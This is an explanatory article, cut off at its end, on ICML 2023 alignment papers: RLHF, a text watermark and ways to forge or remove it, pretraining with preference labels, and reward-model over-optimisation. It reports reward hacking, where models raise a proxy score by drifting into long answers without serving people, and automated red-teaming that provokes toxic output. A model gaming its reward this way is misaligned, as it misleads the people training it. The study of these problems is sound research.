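# ICML 2023 in Honolulu and its papers on language model alignment

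## The conference and language model alignment in July 2023

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly academic conference on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers submit finished papers, other researchers review them, and the accepted ones appear in the conference's proceedings, which have about the same standing as a journal in other fields. The fortieth ICML met at the Hawaii Convention Center in Honolulu from 23 to 29 July 2023.

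ICML 2023 had 7,921 participants, 6,872 of them in Honolulu and the rest online (ICML, 2026). The conference received 6,538 submissions, up from 1,676 in 2017 (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*). The 2026 meeting in Seoul received 24,661.

Sources disagree on how many papers ICML 2023 accepted. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2023 Venue Overview*, a tally built from the reviewing website OpenReview, lists 1,828, of which 155 were presented as talks ("orals") and 1,673 only as posters. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Strong Showing with 24 Papers and an Outstanding Paper Award* gives 1,865. The difference may come from articles already published in a journal, some of which ICML also lists, but this is a guess. On either figure, fewer than three in ten submissions were accepted.

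The conference opened with a day for sponsors on Sunday 23 July, followed by tutorials on Monday, the main sessions from Tuesday to Thursday, and workshops on Friday and Saturday. The main sessions and the workshops drew on work of different ages, which mattered because language models changed greatly within a few months in 2023. According to ICML's published calendar, full papers were due on 26 January, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI released a successor model, GPT-4, in mid-March, the same week that authors were responding to reviewers. Decisions followed on 24 April, and final versions were due on 31 May. Authors could therefore still add remarks about newer models, but the experiments in main-session papers mostly date from 2022.

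Workshops are smaller meetings on a single subject, and they followed a later schedule. The organisers chose them by 16 March, and each workshop then gathered its own papers, which could include work from that spring and summer. ICML did not count a workshop presentation as prior publication unless the workshop archived its papers, so researchers could present unfinished work and submit it for publication later.

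### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It acquires this ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, pretraining adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) so as to lower

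$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The sum is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. Nothing in it rewards truth or good manners. If the training text contains an insult or a false claim, the model does better on this measure by learning to reproduce it, which is how Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis, explains why pretrained models misbehave.

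Developers try to repair this with fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training that changes a pretrained model's behaviour. By 2023 the dominant kind was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, receives a score for it, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the best-known version of RLHF, published in March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They hired 40 contractors to supply the human judgements and worked in three steps.

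1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. This produces an instruction-tuned model. It is possible to skip the step and start from the pretrained "base" model.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked alternative answers that the models had produced. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores a text by how much people are likely to prefer it.
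3. The instruction-tuned model then answered prompts with no human involved. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm pushed the model towards higher scores.

One of the sample prompts in the InstructGPT paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose (the answers here are invented) that answer A lists five concrete suggestions, and that answer B offers two and then wanders off into the history of office work. A contractor prefers A. The reward model, for its part, gives each answer a score $r$, and the standard formula turns the two scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer A:

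$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the prediction is $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. Training on the contractor's choice widens the gap between the scores, which raises the prediction. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. A reward score on its own therefore has no natural zero and no unit, and is used to compare answers.

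The third step needs a brake. In the usual form, which Korbak sets out, the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward of the texts that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution has moved from that of its starting point $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak shows that without the penalty, the ideal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because the defect is in the objective.

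InstructGPT showed that a small amount of this training can greatly improve a model's answers. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarising, the rate of made-up content fell from 41 to 21 percent. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the new model about as much as the others did, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the preferences of those who trained it.

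Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and the fine-tuning made the model worse at some standard language tasks, a decline they called an "alignment tax". They reversed most of this decline by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the third step.

### What "alignment" meant, and how old it was

Ouyang and colleagues defined an aligned model as one that acts as its user intends. Such a model follows explicit instructions and also does what users expect without asking, such as giving truthful answers free of abuse. They acknowledged that the intentions behind the training were mostly those of their contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, not any broader "human values".

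Korbak's definition is narrower still. To align a language model is to constrain its output to satisfy certain preferences of its designers. He considers failures such as offensive language, leaks of private information from the training text, falsehoods, and social bias. He leaves out deliberate misuse and the possibility that a capable model comes to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for, which he calls important problems outside the thesis. The alignment papers of 2023 used the word in roughly the same way. They mostly dealt with models that write unwanted text, a more modest problem than the one in later debates about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes.

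The Honolulu conference was the first ICML after ChatGPT's release, but research on aligning language models was already several years old. RLHF dates from 2017, when researchers used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Others applied it to summarising text in 2019 and 2020. InstructGPT preceded ChatGPT by eight months. In 2022, a team at DeepMind had one language model write questions meant to draw harmful answers from another. The method automated red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

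ICML had seen such work too. At the 2022 conference Korbak and three co-authors presented a way of controlling models that translate, summarise or write code, and it did not rely on RLHF. Their approach, distribution matching, starts by writing down the distribution of texts that one wants and then trains the model towards it. The thesis illustrates the idea with swearing. Take the pretrained model's distribution $\pi_0$, give every text that contains a curse probability zero, and rescale the rest:

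$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,b(x),$$

with $b(x)=0$ for texts with a curse, $b(x)=1$ for all others, and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The target model never swears and otherwise writes exactly as before, so the collapse onto one favourite text cannot arise. The hard part is getting a real model to match $\pi^*$. Korbak's paper for Honolulu a year later moved human preferences into pretraining itself.

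### Machine-written submissions and the awards

ChatGPT also posed a practical problem for the conference, because authors could now have it write their papers. In the call for submissions, the program chairs, who ran the selection of papers, banned papers with "text generated from a large-scale language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT" unless the text was part of an experiment. Researchers objected. VentureBeat quoted a doctoral student in Toronto who, as a non-native English speaker, used such models and compared them to Photoshop, a tool with good and bad uses.

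The chairs then explained in ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* that they had meant to ban only text that a model had written entirely. Authors could still use a model to polish their own writing, as they might use a grammar checker. The chairs said they were being cautious because nobody had settled whether generated text counts as new or derivative, or who owns it, and because they had had less than two months to think about ChatGPT. They would not run automated checks, and would investigate a paper only if someone raised a serious concern about it, as with suspected plagiarism.

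They also admitted that it is hard to tell whether a language model wrote a given passage, so the rule depended almost entirely on authors' honesty. By 2026 the conference also regulated reviewers' use of these tools. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* describes a compromise with two parallel policies, adopted after a survey in which about 40 percent of respondents said that losing help with writing would hamper them or might discourage them from reviewing at all.

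*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, from the University of Maryland, won one of the conference's six outstanding paper awards. It addresses the difficulty the chairs had run into, describing how to place a statistical pattern in generated text that a program can detect but readers do not notice. According to ICML's *Outstanding Paper Awards*, the organisers first drew up a list of 32 candidates from papers with high average review scores and from recommendations by the program committee. A committee of five then picked the winners for clarity, insight, creativity and "potential for lasting impact".

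Review scores are a shaky guide to a paper's later influence. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that award winners averaged 7.72 on the conference's 1-to-10 review scale, against 5.93 for posters. The same research group had asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers, and later counted citations up to November 2024. Among accepted papers, those their authors ranked highest averaged 27 citations, against 14 for those ranked lowest. Sorting the same papers by review score gave a smaller gap, 26 against 18, which could be chance. The most-cited paper in the sample, with 979 citations, had a score of 5 and was accepted only as a poster. Citations are a crude measure of worth, and the sample covers only authors who chose to take part, but these results are good reason not to treat the awards as a forecast of influence.

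The other five winners were about an optimisation method that needs no hand-set learning rate, how neural networks extend logical functions to unseen cases, strategy in games with hidden information, random sampling on networks, and decision-making under uncertainty. None was about alignment. *What's coming up at #ICML2023* (Smith, 2023) lists nine tutorials, one of them on RLHF, and four invited talks, one of them by John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper. Alignment almost certainly made up a smaller share of the papers. The conference's list includes scattered titles about reward models and human feedback among many more on protein design, federated learning and bandit problems.

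## A watermark for text written by language models

The chairs of ICML 2023 had admitted that they could not reliably tell whether a language model wrote a passage. The detection programs of the time were not much more reliable. They looked for traces that models leave by accident, such as sentences that are all about equally predictable. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) argued that these traces might vanish as models improved, and that such programs could lead to false accusations against people who write unusual prose, including non-native speakers. OpenAI withdrew one such detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026).

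A watermark is a trace that the model's operator leaves on purpose. The Maryland method adds one without retraining the model, and the watermark can be detected without access to the model. The award committee mentioned both properties in ICML's announcement. It called the method "simple and novel", praised the theory and the experiments, and thought the paper could have a large influence because synthetic text is hard to detect and audit.

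### Green and red lists

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from raw scores, one score $l_k$ for each token $k$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}.$$

The watermark changes the scores just before this step. At each position, the program does the following.

1. It takes the previous token and computes a hash of it, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token.
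2. It uses this number to start a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the new scores into probabilities, and the model draws its next token from them.

The lists depend on the previous token. The word "grey" might be on the green list after "and" but on the red list after "was", so the text as a whole doesn't favour any fixed set of words.

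Kirchenbauer and colleagues first describe a cruder "hard" rule that bans red tokens outright. It is easy to analyse and produces bad text. After "Barack" the next token is almost always "Obama", and if "Obama" happens to be red, the model cannot write the name. The "soft" rule with $\delta$ mostly avoids this. Adding $\delta$ to a score multiplies that token's weight by $e^\delta$, which is about 7.4 for $\delta=2$. If one green and one red token have equal scores and nothing else is in the running, the green one now gets $7.4/8.4$, or 88 percent. But suppose that the model gives a red token 99 percent and that all its rivals are green. The red token keeps

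$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.01\times 7.4}\approx 0.93.$$

The watermark therefore acts mainly where the model has a real choice. This protects predictable words, and it also limits the method, because predictable text can carry little of the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the amount of choice with what they call spike entropy,

$$S=\sum_k\frac{p_k}{1+m\,p_k},\qquad m=\frac{(1-\gamma)(e^\delta-1)}{1+(e^\delta-1)\gamma},$$

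and prove that the expected share of green tokens is at least $\frac{\gamma e^\delta}{1+(e^\delta-1)\gamma}$ times the average $S$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=2$ the multiplier is 0.88. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a large vocabulary, $S$ is close to 1 and about 88 percent of tokens come out green. If the model is certain of the next token, $S$ is 0.57 and the product is 0.5, the same as chance. Raising $\delta$ does nothing for a token about which the model is completely certain.

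### Counting green tokens

The detector needs only the text, the hash function and the random number generator. It rebuilds the lists position by position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists should land on green a fraction $\gamma$ of the time, so for a text of $T$ tokens the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\text{green}-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations. In the paper's opening example, a model wrote 36 tokens with $\gamma=0.25$. Chance predicts 9 green tokens, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6.75}\approx 2.6$. The text has 28, which gives $z=19/2.6\approx 7.3$. (Kirchenbauer and colleagues print 7.4, and put the probability of such a surplus by luck at about 6 in 100 trillion.) The same model's unmarked answer to the same prompt has a $z$ of 0.31.

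The paper mostly uses a threshold of $z=4$, at which the detector should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. This rate assumes that each token is an independent trial, which isn't true when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human biography that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one random assignment. Counting each such pair only once fixes this.

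Whether 30 false alarms in a million are tolerable depends on how common marked texts are. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, a review of what watermarks need in large-scale use, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) consider a case where one document in a thousand is marked. A detector that catches 90 percent of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others produces 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones per million documents, so only 47.4 percent of its flags are correct. The same calculation at the Maryland threshold gives about 97 percent, if real text behaves as the theory assumes. Phan and colleagues also warn that false alarms can multiply when a detector checks for many different keys.

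### What the tests found

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, an openly available model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each setting the model continued about 500 passages of news-like web text by 200 tokens each. With a threshold of $z=4$, the detector caught these shares of the marked texts:

| Strength $\delta$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 72.9% |
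| 2 | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 100% |

The detector flagged none of the human-written continuations in these runs, though 500 texts are far too few to confirm an error rate of 3 in 100,000. At $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=2$, the marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens out of 200, above both the 129 needed for detection and the theorem's guaranteed average of 142.

The texts that the detector missed were predictable. When the researchers set aside the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all the rest. One miss was an ice hockey report full of scores and time stamps. Another continued a newspaper interview with a footballer, which the model had evidently memorised, since its output began with the same quotation as the real article both with and without the watermark. It is debatable whether the second miss was a failure, since a person wrote those words.

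Editing weakens the watermark slowly. Under the hard rule, changing a token can make both it and the next token non-green, because the next token's list depends on it. An editor who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens to remove as many green tokens as possible still leaves 600 green, with $z\approx 6.3$. An editor who doesn't know the lists would leave about 800 green on average, with $z\approx 19$.

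To test the soft rule, the researchers had a smaller language model, T5-Large, replace words at random places. They scored the detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a marked text above an unmarked one. Replacing 10 percent of the words lowered the AUC by 0.01. Replacing 30 percent lowered it much more, but also tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model and thus a rough sign of bad writing. That increase may be due more to the limits of T5-Large, a model from 2020, than to the watermark, and a better model would presumably do less harm to the prose.

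### Paraphrase, impossibility and unmarked models

Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected the objection that an evader could paraphrase the text by machine. They assumed that evaders would only have models much weaker than the watermarked one, so paraphrasing would make the text worse. They noted that an evader with an equally good model would have no reason to use the watermarked one.

Later studies, which Nemecek and colleagues summarise, found that watermarks of this kind survive light editing and mixing with human text, as long as enough marked tokens remain. Paraphrasing with a second model weakens them substantially, and translation removes them. A theorem also shows that an attacker who can judge the quality of a text and generate rewrites of it can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, likewise treat strong watermarking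 as impossible against an adversary who adapts. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the theorem rules out a permanent mark but does not show that an ordinary user can easily remove one.

That reply seems right, but it narrows the uses of a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted it partly to keep synthetic text out of future training data, where most of the writers have no reason to hide anything. The case for using it to catch propagandists or determined cheats is much weaker, especially since they can switch to models without a watermark. The assumption that public models lag far behind is also much less safe than it was in 2023. Nemecek and colleagues ran experiments on two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and produced the unmarked texts by leaving the watermark off.

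### Forged marks, and a list that never changes

Anyone who knows the green lists can also forge the watermark by writing a text full of green tokens and passing it off as a model's work. Publishing the detector, which the Maryland paper presents as an advantage, makes this easy. As an alternative, the paper proposes adding a secret key to the hash and offering the detector only through a monitored online service.

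Even then, an attacker can collect a lot of marked text and tabulate which tokens follow which. If the lists depend on one previous token and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, a full table takes about 2.5 billion tokens, and a partial one takes fewer. Making the lists depend on more tokens means the attacker needs far more text, but a single edit then changes the lists at several later positions. The researchers suggest two or three tokens as a compromise for the simple rule, and give a more complicated rule that avoids the problem. At ICML 2024, Jovanović and colleagues presented an attack of this general kind, called "watermark stealing".

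Zhao and colleagues, whose paper appeared at one of the Honolulu workshops, instead used a single green list for the whole text. Changing a token then affects only its own colour. Under the hard rule, an editor who changes 200 of 1,000 tokens leaves 800 green in the worst case instead of 600, and $z$ is about 19 instead of 6.3. But an attacker has only one list to learn. Nemecek and colleagues also describe this trade-off, in which the watermark is more robust to editing but somewhat less resistant to reverse engineering. They also mention schemes that let anyone check a mark with a public key but not forge one, which would allow open detection without enabling forgery.

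### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

The green list changes the odds of the model's words, and researchers call schemes that do this distortion-based. Suppose the model gives one word a 70 percent chance and another 30 percent. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=2$, the first word's chance falls to about 65 percent when averaged over all the ways the two words can be coloured.

Another family of watermarks leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and controls only the randomness used to pick from them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this approach to a proposal by Scott Aaronson in 2022. Kirchenbauer and colleagues knew that Aaronson was working on watermarks with OpenAI but had no details to use for a comparison. Christ, Gunn and Zamir devised the strongest version, in which no feasible computation can tell marked from unmarked text without the key.

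SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, belongs to this family in its standard setting. In a simplified version with one round, the program draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities. It gives each candidate a bit, 0 or 1, determined by a secret key, the preceding tokens and the candidate. It then picks the candidate with the higher bit, or picks at random if the bits are equal. In the 70–30 example, both draws are the first word 49 percent of the time, and the draws differ 42 percent of the time. Averaged over all possible keys, the program picks each word in half of the cases where the draws differ, so the first word's total probability is still $0.49+0.21=0.70$. But the chosen candidates have a 1 about 60 percent of the time instead of 50, and a detector with the key can measure this excess. If the model is certain of its next word, both candidates are the same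 and there is no excess, so this family has the same entropy limit as the green list.

The guarantee covers a single response, and with a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. The signal can also be weak. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public code for SynthID-Text on their two models, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts. It detected 39 percent of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400. The Maryland team had detected 98 percent at 200 tokens with a far stricter threshold. The comparison is rough because the models, prompts and detectors differ, and the 2026 test used a simple average rather than the trained detector that the public code also offers. But some loss of strength is to be expected, since the method does not shift the odds.

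The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers did. Llama solved 60.7 percent of programming problems with the watermark and 63.8 percent without it, while Gemma showed no loss. Detection of the watermark in code was barely better than chance, partly because the programs were short.

### From the conference to commercial chatbots

Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text since 2024. It compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million live responses and found no difference, though nobody outside the company could check this. OpenAI built a text watermark but held it back. The reasons it gave in 2024 included that even a low error rate would wrongly flag many texts at scale, and that the watermark could burden non-native speakers who rely on AI to help them write.

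In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn it off. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A program that claimed to remove the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though there was no published evidence that it worked. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed older models, back to Claude Opus 3. Anthropic warns there that a detected mark shows only that Claude may have processed a text, perhaps just to proofread or translate it, and that a missing mark proves nothing. Its detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers.

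Nemecek and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify most of what companies tell users about these watermarks. Anthropic, for example, states that its watermark contains no information about the user. The published method contains none, but a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key matches a text. No outside test would reveal this. Nemecek and colleagues call for independent audits of the keys and for the release of matched watermarked and unwatermarked outputs.

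It is hard for outsiders even to detect the mark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) used a published test that asks a model to complete a sentence with one of four words, such as fruits, right after a string of digits. If the mark depends on the preceding tokens, the model should favour particular fruits after particular digits, however the sentence begins. Ten versions of the test found no such pattern in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. One possible reason, which Desyatirikov reproduced on an open model, is that SynthID-Text leaves repeated strings unmarked. If the program counts strings in the prompt as already seen, it leaves the word being tested unmarked.

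In a redesigned test, the model had to assemble the digits itself. The favoured fruit's share then varied by 57 percentage points with the final digit on Fable, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than others. By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models as watermarked. Sonnet 5 now showed a shift of 47 points in nearly the same pattern, with no refusals, but Haiku 4.5 still showed almost none. The size of a shift is weak evidence of a watermark, since an unmarked open model had also produced a shift of 59 points. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence, and Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift too.

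### Legal duties in Europe and California

Anthropic cites the European Union's AI Act as its reason for marking text. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to make their output machine-readable and detectable as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

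Delbianco and colleagues note that the law requires reliability and robustness only as far as technical feasibility, cost and the state of the art allow, so a watermark does not have to be perfect. About 190 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits them to providing detection. Under the code, each company has its own scheme and keys, and there is no shared detector, so someone who wants to know whether any AI wrote a text would have to ask the companies one by one.

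California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, but it requires marks only on images, video and audio. The state rewrote the act on 30 September through Senate Bill 1000, with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new version applies to any generative AI system publicly accessible in the state, while the old one exempted systems with a million monthly users or fewer. The bill's text, published by CalMatters (2026), still doesn't require marks on written text. Californians who use Claude get watermarked text anyway, because Anthropic had no durable way to limit the mark to Europe and applies it worldwide.

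## Training language models on human preferences

In 2023, developers relied on RLHF and other fine-tuning after pretraining to improve the text their models produced. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether human preferences should be used during pretraining instead.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" argued that fine-tuning has to undo what pretraining taught, and that large models are slow to forget their training data. Removing all objectionable text before pretraining wastes data, and earlier studies had found that it can also make models less robust and more biased. The paper's goal was a model that learns from such text without imitating it.

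### Five ways to use a score

Each of the five alternatives to standard pretraining needs an automatic scorer that gives every sentence, or every line of code, a score $R$. Standard pretraining doesn't use these scores and raises the probability of everything in the data.

- Filtering drops documents with a low average score. The model reads the remaining ones several times, until it has seen as many tokens as it would have otherwise.
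- Conditional training keeps every document and puts a label before each sentence, "good" if its score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't.
- Unlikelihood training treats good sentences in the normal way. In bad sentences it pushes each token's probability $p$ down, by maximising $\log(1-p)$ instead of $\log p$.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's influence on training by $e^{R/\beta}$, so that better sentences count for more. The constant $\beta$ sets how much more.
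- Advantage-weighted regression replaces $R$ in that formula with the difference between $R$ and a running prediction of it, so a sentence counts for more if it is better than expected.

Conditional training was the method that mattered later. In an example with invented text and scores, a document reads, "The council met on Tuesday. Only an idiot would vote for this bridge. Work starts in May." A toxicity scorer estimates the probability that each sentence is offensive as 0.0003, 0.93 and 0.0004. The paper's threshold was 0.00056, so the first and third sentences are labelled good and the second is labelled bad. The model then trains on the labelled document by ordinary next-token prediction. It still learns from the rude sentence that people vote on bridges, but it also learns that rudeness follows the bad label.

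When someone uses the finished model, the program starts the text with the good label and sets the probability of generating either label to zero, so the model can't write a bad label and continue from it. Ideally, the model's output distribution is then the same as the target distribution in Korbak's earlier work on distribution matching.

### What the labels achieved

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They used three tasks, each with its own scorer. A classifier estimated how toxic a text was, a second program counted personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers, and a third counted breaches of PEP 8, the Python style guide. Each trained model then wrote 4,096 texts without a prompt, and the same scorers graded them.

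Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with standard pretraining, and the score was still falling when training ended. The researchers also measured general ability, mainly by the KL divergence between each model and the much larger GPT-3. On all three tasks, no other method beat conditional training on both ability and score. Filtering also performed well and had the best score on Python style, but it reduced ability the most on two of the tasks. The two regression methods improved little on standard pretraining, and the success of unlikelihood training depended heavily on the task.

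To compare this with fine-tuning, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50 or 90 percent of standard pretraining and used the scores only for the rest. On personal data, conditional training from the start produced 0.0013 detected items per character, compared with 0.0018 for fine-tuning on the last 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 for fine-tuning on the last 330 million. (The paper prints "3.3B" for the last 330 million, but its set-up implies about 330 million.) They call pretraining two to three times as effective as the shorter fine-tuning, though these figures give a ratio of about 1.8.

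Even in the shorter run, fine-tuning took up a larger share of training than in comparable work, where it was less than 2 percent. But the model with labels from the start was also trained on ten times as many labelled tokens as the one with the shorter fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether the labels worked better because they came early or because there were more of them. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback.

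They also red-teamed the models, using InstructGPT as the attacker. They started with a pool of prompts that people had written to provoke bad replies. In each round, a program scored every new prompt by the average badness of 512 replies, picked four prompts from the pool, and had InstructGPT write 20 more like them. The program strongly favoured prompts with high scores. For toxicity, a prompt scoring 0.5 was $e^{(0.5-0.1)/0.1}\approx 55$ times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.1.

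After ten rounds of attack, conditional training still beat standard training by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal data. On personal data, the attacker needed ten rounds to make the model trained with labels from the start as bad as a fine-tuned model was after one. The labels slowed the attacks, but every model got worse from round to round with no sign of levelling off, so more rounds would presumably have made them worse still.

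There are other reasons for caution. The models were very small, even for 2023. On a test of writing working programs, conditional training did worse than standard pretraining. The researchers also tried RLHF-style reinforcement learning but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results, so the paper doesn't show that labels in pretraining beat the method most developers were using. Despite the title, no person judged any of the output. The personal-data scorer counted names of people, places and organisations, so an ordinary news report would score badly.

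### When the score stops tracking quality

Using the same scorer to train and grade a model hides a well-known problem. The score is a proxy for what people want, and a model can raise its score without doing more of what they want. In an invited talk in Honolulu, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) presented RLHF as a chain of such proxies, each of which can take the result further from the goal. According to *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, researcher Nathan Lambert's account on Interconnects, Schulman used "over-optimisation" to mean that training on a proxy first improves the real objective and then harms it.

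*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), also an ICML 2023 paper, measured the effect. Because this would take an enormous number of human judgements, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these choices, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked how the gold score changed.

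They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy likes most. For best-of-$n$ there is an exact formula for how far the model's distribution has moved from its starting point:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

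$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off. Both constants depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The first curve is a parabola with its peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ (invented values). The peak is at $d=2$, where KL is 4 and the gold score is $2\times(1-0.5)=1$. Solving the KL formula gives $n\approx 147$. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the gold score falls to 0.95, and with 60,000 it falls to 0.66, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to 60,000.

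They suspect that the decline comes mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit. They had seen models drift into very long answers for this reason. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

The KL penalty, which is usually used in RLHF to limit how far the model moves from its starting point, had an effect similar to stopping training early. It brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. KL distance is also a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement.

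Lambert objected that all this concerns simulated rewards. A gold model that itself learned from human choices may differ from people in the same ways as the proxies do, and Gao and colleagues concede that their set-up leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Later work has extended the curves but still uses a model in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons directly, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted a new law to proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, with a gold model of 70 billion.

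Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known of these direct methods, had a poster in Honolulu. Lambert was not yet convinced that it would do better than RLHF.

Even a perfect reward model would leave open the question of whose preferences it has learned. In another ICML 2023 paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned liberal, and the models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people over 65. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the mismatch. These results lend some support to the InstructGPT paper's admission that the model's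 training mostly reflected the intentions of contractors and OpenAI staff.

### Preferences in pretraining since 2023

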